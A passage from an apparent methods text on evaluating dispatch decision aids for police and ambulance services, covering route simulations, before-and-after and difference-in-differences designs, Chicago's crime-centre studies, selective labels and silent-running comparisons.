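The logs did offer one check on the simulator. In the first and third cases, somebody had spotted the suspects, and the first sighting lay on the simulated routes. Nobody saw the suspects in the second case. Van Droffelaar takes the two matches as a sign that the routes are not unrealistic and says that they do not validate the model. That seems right, because a thousand routes touch many main roads, so a sighting on one of those roads would match many different simulators, including poor ones. Counting how many of the routes pass the sighting,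 and comparing that number with a rival simulator's, would be a better test, but the chapter does not do this. It also does not check whether a car seen at that spot would then have reached one of the computed positions.

None of the three cases shows that the software would have led to more arrests. The police know how each raid ended with the cars where they were, but the outcome with the cars elsewhere was only simulated. No dispatcher saw the computed positions at the time, so even a perfect simulator would have given only the value of following the advice exactly (Y(A) in the earlier notation), not what a dispatcher would have done with it.

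### A second car near Nijmegen

Van Droffelaar's scoring rule also assumes that a police car stops every suspect who passes it, though on a busy road suspects can slip past in traffic. She regards this assumption as one of the main reasons why the real deployments look wasteful next to the computed ones. To show how it could be relaxed, she gives an example in which each car catches 80% of the suspects who pass. The 80% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

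If each car has the same independent chance p of detecting a passing suspect, and a share s of all routes passes k cars at the same place, those cars stop a share

$$s\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)$$

In the second case, a single car near Nijmegen could intercept 73.9% of the routes. With p = 0.8, that car stops 0.739 × 0.8 = 59.1% of all routes. Two cars stop 0.739 × 0.96 = 70.9%, so the second car, which added nothing under the original rule, now adds almost 12 percentage points. A third would add 2.4 points and a fourth about half a point.

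A dispatcher can also use the formula to decide when to send the second car somewhere else. A first car at another crossing stops 80% of the routes that use it, so it beats a second car near Nijmegen only if that crossing carries more than 0.739 × 0.2 = 14.8% of all routes. Only 26.1% of routes avoid Nijmegen, so few crossings, if any, could carry that many. On this assumption, the dispatchers were right to double up on the main road. Putting five cars there is harder to justify from the formula alone, since the fifth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the share of routes stopped.

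Imperfect detection changes the overall scores too. If each route passes just one car in the software's 11-car deployment for the second raid, the software's score falls from 100% to 80%. Suppose also that the dispatchers' five cars covered all the traffic near Nijmegen, and that each of the other routes they intercepted passed a single car. The dispatchers' score then falls only from 84.6% to about 82.4%, slightly above the software's, but with five more cars. Adding one car near Nijmegen would raise the software's score to almost 92%, still with four fewer cars than the control room used. So the software could still outscore the dispatchers on the simulated routes, but it would save fewer cars than promised.

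The saving shrinks further if the cars' chances of success are not independent. When the description of the getaway car is wrong, all the crews along the road are looking for the wrong vehicle, and a second car helps less than the formula implies. The saving also shrinks if one car cannot make an arrest alone. Van Droffelaar notes that a first sighting usually starts a pursuit, in which several police cars have to box the suspects in. With only one car at each crossing, a crew may therefore see the suspects but fail to stop them. The seven cars that intercept every simulated route in the third case are perhaps lookouts rather than a replacement for 22 cars.

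Another practical constraint, which the software ignored, is that police cars normally stay within their own operating area. Limiting the positions available to each car would be an easy fix, but it could lower the computed scores.

### Three further tests that van Droffelaar proposes

Van Droffelaar concludes that simulating routes can reveal gaps in a deployment and that optimising positions could reduce the number of cars needed. But she wants at least three more kinds of test before any control room uses the software.

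She would first add past cases covering other crimes and other ways of fleeing, and interview dispatchers about why their positions differ from the computed ones. This would broaden the selection of cases and might recover some information the simulator lacked. But if the new cases were scored by the same rule, the software could hardly fail to win those too.

She also proposes having dispatchers and the software each suggest positions for typical cases, whether or not those cases appear in the records. Discussing the differences could show what either had missed. This would take less time than searching old logs and could cover the fast incidents that staff document badly. She suggests it could also train dispatchers, even if the software never went live. But a made-up case has no real outcome, so when the positions differ, somebody still has to judge which are better.

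Finally, she proposes randomised controlled trials, in which chance determines whether dispatchers get the software's advice. She would test the computed positions in low-stakes cases, such as stopping people with outstanding fines. Of the three proposals, only this one could show whether the police catch more people. She worries that an improvement would be hard to establish because every incident is unique. That seems less of an obstacle than she suggests, because random assignment balances the differences between incidents on average, though it may take thousands of incidents. The choice of cases troubles me more, because a driver with unpaid fines may not know that anyone is looking and will probably take the usual road home, unlike a gang in a stolen car.

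### How a stronger comparison would work

Evaluators who want to keep the historical design could improve it considerably by changing the routes, how they sample cases and how they judge the results.

Scoring should use routes that the optimiser was not given. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) describes holding back part of the data as the gold standard for estimating how a decision rule will perform on new cases. For the Dutch software, the simplest way to do this would be to generate another 1,000 routes from the same simulator. That would remove the part of the advantage that is due to chance. But Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data does not help when the model is wrong, because the new routes contain the same errors.

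Routes from a different simulator would be a harder test. Van Droffelaar had already scored positions this way elsewhere in the dissertation and found that assumptions about fugitives can change the advice. The code is available in *Data underlying the publication*. The tracks of real suspects would be the best test. Dutch police can use traffic cameras that read number plates. If they knew a suspect's plate and kept the readings, these could show part of the route, even for suspects who got away.

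The evaluator should also draw the cases at random before looking at how well staff documented them. Suppose she draws 60 chases, and only 24 have usable positions. In 18 of those 24, the software's deployment does better on the new routes. Reporting a success rate of 75% would assume that the other 36 chases resemble the documented ones. The rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 30% (18 of 60), if the software did worse in all 36, to 90% (54 of 60), if it did better in all of them. A range that wide is not much use for deciding whether to buy the software, but it shows how much the missing records matter, which she would not see if she chose only well-documented cases.

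Experienced dispatchers from another region could then judge the deployments without relying on a simulator. For each chase, they would receive the information the control room had at the time, including anything it knew about the suspects, and two unlabelled maps, one showing the cars' real positions and the other showing the positions computed by the software. The software would have to keep cars within their operating areas, or the judges would soon learn to recognise its maps by the cars outside their own district.

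The judges must not know how the chase ended. If they knew that the suspects had crossed the border at a small bridge, they would tend to prefer whichever map had a car there, even if nothing at the time had suggested the suspects would go that way. Hiding the outcome also lets the evaluator test the judges by asking them to estimate the chance of an arrest for each real deployment and comparing their estimates with the results. If the deployments they rated highly led to no more arrests than the others, their preference for the software's positions would be weak evidence that those positions were better.

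## Comparing results before and after the aid arrives

Once a control room puts an aid into service, an evaluator can try to estimate its effect on real outcomes instead of simulated ones. She needs only dates and results, which even a room that cannot replay its incidents will usually have. She has to estimate what the results would have been without the aid from the room's own past, other rooms, or both.

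### The plain before-and-after comparison

Suppose a police control room starts using an interception aid on 1 January. Crews intercepted 33% of fleeing suspects in the year before and 39% in the year after. The simple before-and-after estimate of the aid's effect is an increase of 6 percentage points.

That is right only if the rate would have stayed at 33% without the aid. If the rate was already rising by 4 points a year, perhaps because the police kept adding traffic cameras, the aid contributed 2 points. If it was rising by 6 points a year, the aid contributed nothing. The evaluator cannot determine which of these happened from two yearly averages.

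### How far historical controls have misled doctors

Medical researchers have used the same design for decades and have measured how misleading it can be. In a historically controlled trial, doctors give a new treatment to current patients and compare them with earlier patients who did not get it. In 1982, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith compared 56 historically controlled trials with 50 randomised trials of the same six treatments, among them coronary artery surgery and a drug for colon cancer. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* (Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues, 2003) reports that the new treatment came out ahead in 79% of the historically controlled trials and 20% of the randomised ones. Statistical adjustment for differences between the patients barely changed the results.

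The gap between 79% and 20% may not be due to the historical controls alone, because the two sets of trials could have differed in other ways, such as which patients they enrolled. Sacks and his co-authors also counted a trial as favourable if its investigators said it was, even without a statistical test. Deeks and colleagues reviewed eight comparisons of randomised and non-randomised research, including Sacks's. Two reported remarkably similar results from both kinds of study, while five found differences in many areas of medicine, with no consistent direction.

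Deeks and colleagues built randomised trials and historically controlled studies from the same patients. They took the International Stroke Trial, in which doctors had randomly assigned stroke patients to aspirin or no aspirin, and divided the patients in each of 14 regions into an earlier and a later half. From these they drew 14,000 small studies of each kind. Results were statistically significant in 11% of the randomised trials and 20% of the historically controlled studies.

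Averaged over all the regions, the historical controls gave almost exactly the right answer, because errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other. Within a single region, they could be very wrong. In Sweden, 81% of the historically controlled studies found a significant benefit from aspirin, compared with 4% of the randomised trials. In Scotland, the randomised trials on average favoured aspirin, but the historically controlled studies made it look harmful. A control room that compares itself with its own past is like a single region, so errors elsewhere can't cancel its own.

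Deeks and colleagues tried four strategies to adjust for measured differences between earlier and later patients, and none removed the bias adequately. Logistic regression, the most familiar, made it worse on average. Using only studies whose two groups looked alike did not reliably help either. In a second trial, of surgery on the neck arteries, the historically controlled studies with no significant difference between the groups at the outset were further from the randomised result than the rest. So even if a control room finds the same mix of call types in both years, the years may not be comparable.

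Historical controls may also favour whatever is new. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, studied childhood cancer trials, because patients are few and researchers often rely on past cases. They compared the actual outcomes of patients on standard treatment with those the trial planners had expected. The patients did better than expected in 34 of 47 comparisons, and by 3.8 percentage points on average. The median gain from a new treatment was 6.5 points when measured against the planners' expectations, but 2.0 points when measured against the actual control patients.

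The planners' figures stand in for the data that a real historical study would have used, and planners may have had their own reasons for caution. Still, we would expect this pattern if care in general keeps improving. Control rooms' results could also improve regardless of the aid, as phones locate callers more precisely and cameras multiply. They could also worsen if call volumes grow faster than the number of crews, and a plain before-and-after comparison would then hide a real benefit.

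### Interrupted time series

With monthly figures, an evaluator can estimate the trend before the launch and check whether the results depart from it afterwards. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series. Let Y_t be the interception rate in month t, let T be the first month with the aid, and let L_t be 0 before T and 1 from then on. She fits the regression

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 L_t + \beta_3 (t-T)L_t + \varepsilon_t$$

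Here β₁ is the monthly rise before the launch, β₂ is the jump at the launch, β₃ is the change in the monthly rise afterwards, and ε_t is noise.

Suppose the rate in the example rose by half a point every month, from 30.25% in the first month to 41.75% in the last. The averages for the two years are still 33% and 39%, but β₂ and β₃ are both zero, so the aid appears to have had no effect. If the trend had instead been a rise of a third of a point a month both before and after the launch, the same two averages would imply a jump of 2 points at the launch.

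The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the aid and that nothing else changed the results at launch. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* argues that a series without a comparison group is considerably more vulnerable to confounding than researchers often acknowledge. Its test case is the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery decided who could apply for public insurance. This allowed the time series results to be compared with randomised ones, and the comparison showed that the time series could mislead.

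A single control room will also struggle to get a precise estimate. If it handles 1,000 chases a year, it has about 83 a month, and the monthly rate has a standard error of roughly 5 points from chance alone. With twelve months on either side of the launch, the standard error of the jump is about 4.3 points, even if the months are independent. The plain comparison is more precise, with a standard error of 2.1 points, but it is more likely to be biased.

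### A comparison room without the aid

Another control room can show what happened over the same period where nobody had the aid. Suppose crews in a similar room intercepted 30% of suspects in the first year and 34% in the second. The difference-in-differences method subtracts that room's change from the change in the room with the aid:

$$(39 - 33) - (34 - 30) = 2 \text{ points}$$

The rooms need not start from the same rate. The necessary assumption, which statisticians call parallel trends, is that the room with the aid would also have risen by 4 points if it had never installed the software. Whether the plain or the controlled figure is closer to the truth depends on how much the aided room would have improved anyway:

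| Rise the aided room would have had anyway | True effect of the aid | Plain comparison | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 | 6 (correct) | 2 (4 too low) |
| 4 points | 2 | 6 (4 too high) | 2 (correct) |
| 6 points | 0 | 6 (6 too high) | 2 (2 too high) |

An upward trend that both rooms share therefore cancels out of the controlled estimate, but a trend in only one room biases it. A badly chosen comparison room can make the estimate less accurate. If the second room improved by 4 points because its force bought faster cars, subtracting those points understates the aid's benefit in the first room by 4 points.

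Nobody can observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel without the aid, but the evaluator can check whether they were parallel earlier by running the same calculation on two years of data from before the launch. If the room that later received the aid had gone from 27% to 33% while the other went from 26% to 30%, the calculation would show an "effect" of 2 points before there was any aid. The 2 points found after the launch would then look like a continuation of that earlier difference in trends.

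The controlled estimate is also noisier, because it combines four uncertain rates. With 1,000 chases per room per year, its standard error is 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point estimate runs from about −4 to 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, the evaluator would need about 17,500 chases per room per year, which is more than any room is likely to have. That calculation accounts only for chance in individual chases. With two rooms, if a popular supervisor retired from one of them, that could move the result as much as the aid does. The only protection is to use several comparison rooms.

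### A staggered roll-out

A large police force or ambulance service often installs new software in one control room at a time, so the rooms still waiting can serve as comparisons for those that have started. The main advantage over a single launch date is that other causes are easier to rule out. If interceptions jump in March in one city, in July in a second and in November in a third, each time just after the launch, a mild winter or a new national law is an unlikely explanation.

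The evaluator still has to assume that all the rooms would have followed parallel trends without the aid, and that the launch order was unrelated to how each room's results were about to change. That assumption is doubtful if managers start with the worst-performing room or the one with the keenest staff. If they drew lots for the order, the roll-out would become a randomised trial.

Evaluators have commonly pooled all the rooms in one regression that adjusts for each room and each month. This can misstate the aid's effect because the regression also uses rooms that already have the aid as comparisons for rooms that start later. Suppose the aid adds 2 points to a room's rate at first and 5 points in total once dispatchers are used to it. The northern room starts in January and the southern room in July. In July, the northern room's gain grows from 2 points to 5, so its rate rises by 3 points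 while the southern rate rises by 2. Comparing them puts the effect on the southern room at −1 point, although the aid has helped both. The evaluator can avoid this error by comparing each room only with rooms that do not yet have the aid, but then the last room to start has no comparison.

### Other changes that can pass for an effect

Chases and emergency calls differ from one year to the next. In the invented control room with the incomplete log, police made an arrest in 60% of calm chases and 20% of urgent ones. If the share of calm chases rises from 50% to 65%, the overall arrest rate rises from 40% to 46% even if every dispatcher works exactly as before. The evaluator can recalculate the second year's rate using the first year's mix, but only for features that staff recorded, and the results from the stroke trial suggest that she should not expect too much from this adjustment. An aid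 can also change the mix. If alerts lead staff to classify more doubtful calls as cardiac arrests, the patients in that category are no longer comparable with last year's.

Decision aids usually arrive with other changes, such as a new dispatch system, training, extra screens and perhaps closer management attention to response times. Because these all start on the same day, neither a time series nor an ordinary comparison room can separate their effects. It would help to install the new dispatch system six months before switching on the advice, or to use a comparison room that gets the new system without the advice.

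The reason for buying the aid may also distort the result. Imagine twenty control rooms that all have an underlying interception rate of 36% and handle 1,000 chases a year. Chance alone will give the unluckiest room a rate of about 33%. If the force gives that room the aid because of its bad year, its rate should recover by about 3 points even if the software is useless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing the room with a typical one would not remove this effect, because the typical room had no bad year to recover from.

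Offenders adapt to new police tactics, so an average over the first few months can overstate the lasting benefit. In the regression above, a fading benefit would appear as a negative β₃. Gangs may also move into the comparison room's area. If the more skilful drivers do this and lower that room's interception rate by a percentage point, the difference-in-differences estimate rises by a point without any added benefit from the aid. A comparison room further away would be less exposed to this problem, though probably less similar.

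Software that stores incidents automatically can change the success rate just because staff no longer choose which incidents to log, and it can change the number of recorded incidents even more. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016), which uses data from Washington, D.C., notes that acoustic gunshot sensors record two to four times as many incidents of shots fired as emergency call systems do. A police force that counted gunfire from calls one year and from sensors the next would record a sharp rise even if the amount of gunfire had not changed. To compare the two years, it would need to keep counting from calls after the sensors were installed.

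### Three evaluations of Chicago's district support centres

In early 2017, Chicago's police began opening Strategic Decision Support Centers in the city's districts. Each centre gives the district's commanders a crime analyst, more cameras and other technology, and a routine for planning the day's work. The centres are broader than a dispatcher's decision aid, but their evaluators had to rely on the same kind of administrative data and met several of the problems above.

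Researchers at RAND, led by John Hollywood, estimated that a district could expect crime to fall after opening a centre. Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019) gives their estimates for ten types of crime, which range from a 4.1% fall in battery to a 14.8% fall in robbery, with burglary falling 12.9%. Hollywood said the centres supported much greater awareness and rapid decisions based on it.

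The main objection is that, after homicides in Chicago rose by 60% in 2016, the city gave the first centres to the districts with the most gun violence and the largest recent increases. Some of that surge would probably have subsided anyway, so a before-and-after comparison was likely to show an improvement even if the centres had no effect. Comparing these districts with calmer ones would not solve the problem, for the reason given above.

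In *Policing and Management*, Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022) used synthetic controls, among other methods. They compared each Chicago police district with a weighted mixture of other areas, choosing the weights so that the mixture followed the same path as the district before the launch. Chicago has only 22 police districts, too few to show how large a gap could arise by chance, so they also created artificial districts by resampling. They estimate that shootings and violent felonies fell by 32% in the first month and by 21% over the first three months, with no detectable change in arrests or stops.

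Those two figures imply that the fall in the second and third months averaged only about 15%, if the months were otherwise alike. Offenders may have adapted, staff may have lost their early enthusiasm, or the first month may have been unusually good by chance. Three months is also a short period for judging a permanent change. The researchers' centre, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, supplied analytical support to the new centres, which the paper discloses as a potential conflict of interest.

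The estimates seem more credible to me as evidence that the whole package reduced violence for a while than as evidence about any part of it. Kapustin and colleagues regard the centres as an improvement in management, whereas Hollywood emphasised awareness and quick decisions. District crime figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the analyst, the cameras and the planning routine were introduced together. The districts also differed in how well they used the package. The police had adopted a prediction tool that chose at random which high-crime areas to show officers, which let the researchers measure how closely each district followed the tool, and they found that this varied.

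A third evaluation, *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2024), estimated the centres' effect on clearance, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. The centres opened over three years, and the study used a difference-in-differences design. Clearance rose by 5% for violent crime, 12% for property crime and 11% overall. This is rather indirect evidence about dispatch, because camera footage can help a detective a week later without having changed where anyone sent a car. Clearance is also a ratio, so it would rise if the centres mainly prevented the crimes that are hardest to solve.

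Studies published in 2025 still evaluate crime centres as a whole. *An Extended Impact Evaluation of Real-Time Crime Center (RTCC) Technologies* (Guerette, Przeszlowski and colleagues, 2025) examined violent crime cases, and *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) applied a version of the synthetic control method to a district-level strategy. Neither isolates the effect of recommending to a dispatcher which car to send.

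### Gunshot alerts and the other calls

Chicago also installed gunshot sensors district by district. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used the staggered dates to study the police response to urgent 911 calls, most of which had nothing to do with the sensors. After a district got the sensors, the time from call to dispatch rose by about a minute, and the time from call to arrival rose by nearly two minutes.

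This is probably because each alert occupies a crew that could have gone to a caller, as with the burglary call that goes unanswered while a car waits at the bridge for the jeweller's robber. Dispatch records for all calls can reveal this problem without any audio, but replaying individual incidents would not have revealed it.

The study has the usual weakness of relying on a roll-out whose order officials chose. The police expanded the sensors and opened the support centres in many of the same districts at around the same time, so the estimate depends on how well the study separates their effects. To judge whether the sensors do more harm than good, we would also need to weigh the slower response to other calls against what the police achieved by answering the alerts.

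### What to save before the launch

A control room can do little about most of these problems once the aid is running, because the evidence it needs comes from before the launch. Two years of monthly baseline data seems a reasonable minimum. For the room with 1,000 chases a year, a second year of baseline reduces the standard error of the jump from 4.3 points to 3.6, assuming a year of data after the launch. A third year reduces it only to 3.4, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the months with the aid. The second year also lets the evaluator see each season twice, which matters if suspects escape more easily on long winter nights. If the room bought the aid because of a bad spell, the baseline should start well before that spell.

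The control room should keep a record of each incident as well as the monthly totals. Each record should include the time of the call, the type and urgency of the incident, the number of cars available, the time of dispatch and the result. Without these details, nobody can later check whether the mix of incidents changed. Before the launch, someone should also compare a sample of calls with the records to find and fix any gaps.

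Definitions have to stay the same throughout the comparison. Staff should write down when response time starts and what counts as an interception, for example whether it includes a suspect whom the police arrest at home the next morning. If the new software uses another definition, the control room should record results under both for several months before and after the launch. It is safer to take results from records that the aid does not create or change, such as custody records for the police or hospital records for an ambulance service.

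Before anyone knows the results, the evaluator should choose at least one comparison room, and preferably three or four. Good candidates use the same dispatch system, have had similar trends for two years and cover areas far enough away that offenders will not move there. Each has to agree to supply the same data and to do without the aid for the length of the evaluation, which may take some persuading if the software has a good reputation.

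Finally, every participating room should keep a dated list of other changes, including new shift patterns, software updates, vacancies, extra cameras, closed roads and changes to pursuit rules. The list should also record why managers bought the aid when they did. Keeping it takes a few minutes a week. Without it, staff are unlikely to remember two years later that, for example, the night shift gained a second dispatcher in the month the aid arrived.

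## Inferring unaided decisions from dispatch logs

A control room that recorded no baseline before buying its decision aid still has the logs made since. If the aid stores its advice, an evaluator can look up what it recommended in each incident, what the dispatcher did and how the incident ended. She can also calculate the share of incidents in which the dispatcher's action matched the advice (the "following rate"). But she cannot measure the aid's effect from these logs alone, because the dispatcher saw the advice every time, so they contain no unaided decisions for comparison.

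### Why rejected advice makes a poor comparison

Suppose the log covers 1,000 chases. Dispatchers followed the software's advice in 700 and rejected it in 300. Police made an arrest in 50% of the chases where dispatchers followed the advice and 40% of those where they rejected it. A supplier might present the 10-point gap as the benefit of following the advice.

The same gap can appear when the advice makes no difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example of uneven logging, that 60% of calm chases and 20% of urgent ones end in an arrest, whether or not the dispatcher follows the advice. Dispatchers follow it in 525 calm chases and 175 urgent ones, and reject it in 150 of each. They reject it more often in urgent chases, perhaps because they have less time to read the screen. Arrests are then made in 315 + 35 = 350 of the 700 chases where dispatchers followed the advice (50%), and in 90 +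 30 = 120 of the 300 where they rejected it (40%).

If staff record urgency, the evaluator can compare chases of similar urgency. But dispatchers also reject advice for reasons that nobody records. One may know that roadworks have closed the bridge, so following the software would have made things worse. Another may distrust the software most when the suspect has already slipped past two cars and the chase is probably lost anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) identifies staff discretion and unrecorded information as likely confounders wherever people make the final decision, and warns that evaluators cannot tell from the data whether such confounders are present.

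### The selective labels problem

When a police car waits at the bridge, nobody learns whether a car at the junction would have caught the robber. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases him. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those the judge kept in jail. The problem is worse when the judge acts on information that the records lack, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out.

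Lakkaraju and colleagues also proposed contraction, a partial way round the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built on it to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues explain in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024). Contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An ambulance control room could adapt it if calls reached its dispatchers more or less at random. Suppose one dispatcher sends ambulances to 90 of every 100 callers and another to 80, and the first dispatcher's crews find 45 real emergencies. The evaluator has the software remove the ten calls it ranks as least urgent from those 90, and the crews' records show that one of the ten was an emergency. That leaves 44 emergencies for 80 ambulances. If the second dispatcher's 80 ambulances reached only 40 emergencies,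 the software chose better with the same number of vehicles. The evaluator can make this comparison without knowing what happened to the callers who got no ambulance.

Contraction works only if one of the possible decisions reveals the answer, as sending a crew reveals whether the caller needed one. It does not work for choosing between the bridge and the junction, because neither position shows what the other would have achieved. The method also needs dispatchers who disagree. If none of them ever sends an ambulance to a certain kind of call, no crew finds out whether those callers needed one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from the experts' consistent decisions in such cases, where there is reason to think that the consistency reflects expertise. This is risky when evaluating an aid, because a good aid might correct a mistake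 that every dispatcher makes.

Recognition of cardiac arrest largely escapes the problem, because the later diagnosis does not depend on what the dispatcher decided.

### The best and worst cases

Without any assumption about why dispatchers rejected the advice, the evaluator can still calculate how good or bad the aid could be. In the 1,000 chases, the police made 350 + 120 = 470 arrests, a success rate of 47%. Had the room always followed the software, the 700 chases in which it did so would have ended the same way, with 350 arrests. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have ended. If following the advice would have failed in all of them, the aid alone would have succeeded in 35% of chases, and if it would have worked in all of them, in 65%. With f for the following rate and s for the success rate where dispatchers followed the advice,

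$$f s \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y(A)] \;\le\; f s + (1-f)$$

The range is as wide as the share of advice that dispatchers rejected, here 30 points. It includes 47%, so an evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the room would do better by always following the software. The room would do better if following the advice in the 300 rejected cases would have led to more than 120 arrests. An evaluator can narrow the range to 35%–47% by assuming that dispatchers' own choices did at least as well as the rejected advice, but that assumption rules out from the start that the software was better.

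These data don't show what the dispatcher would have decided alone. She may or may not have had the same idea when she followed the advice, and seeing advice she rejected may still have pushed her towards a third option. Suppose it did not, and that in the 300 chases where she rejected the advice she did what she would have done anyway. The 120 arrests from those chases then count towards her unaided total, and the other 700 chases could add anything from 0 to 700 arrests. Her unaided success rate would therefore lie between 12% and 82%, and the effect of the aid between −35 and +35 percentage points.

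### Silent running

A control room can fill this gap with silent running, in which the software computes and stores its advice but does not show it to staff. The dispatcher then makes an unaided decision, and the evaluator can compare it with advice she never saw. Suppose the room had done this for 1,000 similar chases before switching the advice on:

| | Silent running | Advice on screen |
|---|---|---|
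| Decision matched the advice | 600 chases, 310 arrests | 700 chases, 350 arrests |
| Decision differed from it | 400 chases, 140 arrests | 300 chases, 120 arrests |
| Success of the dispatcher alone | 45% | unknown |
| Success of the dispatcher with the aid | unknown | 47% |
| Success of the aid alone | 31% to 71% | 35% to 65% |

Decisions matched the advice 60% of the time when it was hidden and 70% of the time when it was shown. If the advice never leads a dispatcher away from the recommended action, and changes neither her timing nor her choice among the other options, then showing it changed 100 decisions and cannot have raised or lowered the arrest rate by more than 10 percentage points. There were 20 more arrests. In that case, the 100 changed decisions led to arrests 20 percentage points more often than the decisions they replaced would have.

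That calculation treats the two sets of chases as interchangeable. The difference between 45% and 47% has a standard error of 2.2 points from chance alone, and comparing two periods has the same problems as any before-and-after study. Alternating silent and live weeks would reduce those problems. The Swedish ambulance trial avoided them by hiding its risk scores at random.

The timing of the silent period also matters, because people learn from software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how repeated exposure to an algorithm changes later decisions and so biases case-by-case comparisons. A dispatcher who has watched the aid pick the same bridge for a year may pick it herself on a silent day. A silent period before the launch records the decisions of staff who have never seen the advice, whereas one after the launch records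 what staff would do if the software failed, which is a different quantity, though also worth knowing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that the way researchers distribute aided cases among staff can lead them to underestimate an aid's effect, even when the aided cases are the same.

Running the software silently, with its advice hidden from dispatchers, costs little. But the control room has to store the advice when it is produced, since rerunning the software later may use details that staff added or corrected afterwards. It also has to record what the dispatcher did, using vehicle locations if staff do not type in the positions. Managers should decide beforehand what to do if the software detects a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher has missed.

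### Comparing the aid alone with present practice

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method for judging, before launch, whether software alone would outperform the people now making the decisions. Their idea is to ignore the cases on which the two agree. Suppose an ambulance service runs its software silently for 1,000 calls and learns whether a call was an emergency only if a crew goes:

| Dispatchers | Software | Calls | Emergencies found |
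|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | 500 | 400 |
| Send | Do not send | 100 | 60 |
| Do not send | Send | 100 | unknown |
| Do not send | Do not send | 300 | unknown |

A decision is right if it sends a crew to an emergency or withholds one from a caller who doesn't need it. The dispatchers were right in 460 of the calls they sent crews to and in 0 to 400 of the rest, so their accuracy lies between 46% and 86%. By the same reasoning, the software's accuracy lies between 44% and 84%. Judging by the difference between these ranges, the software could be anywhere from 42 percentage points less accurate than the dispatchers to 38 points more accurate.

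That range is far too wide because its ends rest on contradictory assumptions. The lower end requires counting the 300 callers in the last row as emergencies when scoring the software and as non-emergencies when scoring the dispatchers. The software and the dispatchers are either both right or both wrong about each of these callers, so the row doesn't affect the difference between them. Among the 100 calls where only the dispatchers sent a crew, they were right 60 times and the software 40 times. Among the 100 where only the software would have sent one, it could have made up to 100 more or 100 fewer correct decisions than the dispatchers. The true difference therefore lies between −12 and +8 points.

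Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about the callers whom only the software would have helped. If the evaluator has reason to believe that between 10 and 40 of those 100 were emergencies, the range becomes −10 to −4 points, which means the dispatchers did better than the software. An evaluator can derive such limits from a sensitivity model, which caps the influence of unrecorded information. With a cap of 2, whatever dispatchers know but do not record can at most double or halve the odds that they send a crew to a caller with given recorded details. Evaluators cannot determine the right cap from the data, so they should report results for several. They can also derive limits when calls are assigned almost at random to staff with different habits. The method also assumes that every kind of call has some chance of either decision, and that a decision about one patient does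 not affect the condition of another.

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 synthetic patient records, modelled on real ones from a programme that gives high-risk patients extra care. Doctors had used a risk score to help them choose whom to enrol. The researchers asked whether the score alone would have done better, judged by how many of the patients it turned away did not need the programme. With a sensitivity model, the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65, according to their narrower range. The conventional range was conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers caution that synthetic data cannot establish whether the score alone would do better in the real programme.

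A control room can use this framework to determine whether the software should replace the dispatcher's judgement, but not whether showing her the advice would improve that judgement.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

The framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues, introduced earlier with the bail trial, answers that second question, provided that staff see the advice in some cases and not in others. They show that an evaluator can find the difference in error rates between aided and unaided decisions without knowing either rate.

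Suppose dispatchers decide whether a patient can wait or needs an ambulance at once. In 1,000 calls without advice, they let 600 patients wait, and 30 of them deteriorate. In 1,000 comparable calls with advice, they let 650 wait, and 25 deteriorate. The advice has therefore prevented five dangerous delays. Nobody knows how many of the patients who got an ambulance at once could have waited, but the total number who could wait safely should be the same in both groups. Without advice, 570 of them waited, and with it, 625. The aided dispatchers must therefore have sent 55 fewer unnecessary urgent ambulances:

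$$\text{change in unnecessary urgent dispatches} = 570 - 625 = -55$$

Here the advice reduces both kinds of error. If dangerous delays had risen by five while unnecessary dispatches fell by 55, the aid would be worth having only if an unnecessary dispatch did more than one eleventh of the harm of a dangerous delay. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a test of which relative weights for the two errors the data support.

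The cases where staff saw the advice must be comparable to those where they did not. A lottery guarantees this, but the method also applies to ordinary logs if, among cases with the same recorded features, chance determines whether staff saw the advice. A server failure on random evenings might meet this condition, but a dispatcher's choice to open the advice window would not. The framework allows the dispatcher's own decisions to depend on unrecorded facts, which is a great advantage here because she will always know things that the log does not contain.

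The method fits yes-or-no decisions best. *Triage Score* (2026) compares the same three ways of deciding but allows recommendations with more than two values, so it may better suit a choice among several junctions. The definition of an error is also a problem, because Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by what would happen under the milder option, such as letting the patient wait. An urgent dispatch therefore counts as correct if the patient would deteriorate while waiting, even if the patient would also deteriorate with an immediate ambulance.

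The evaluator can only put bounds on how well the aid would decide alone, as in the example of the 1,000 chases, but can calculate those bounds for any software that can process the old cases, including products that nobody used at the time. In the bail data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would have made worse decisions than the judge.

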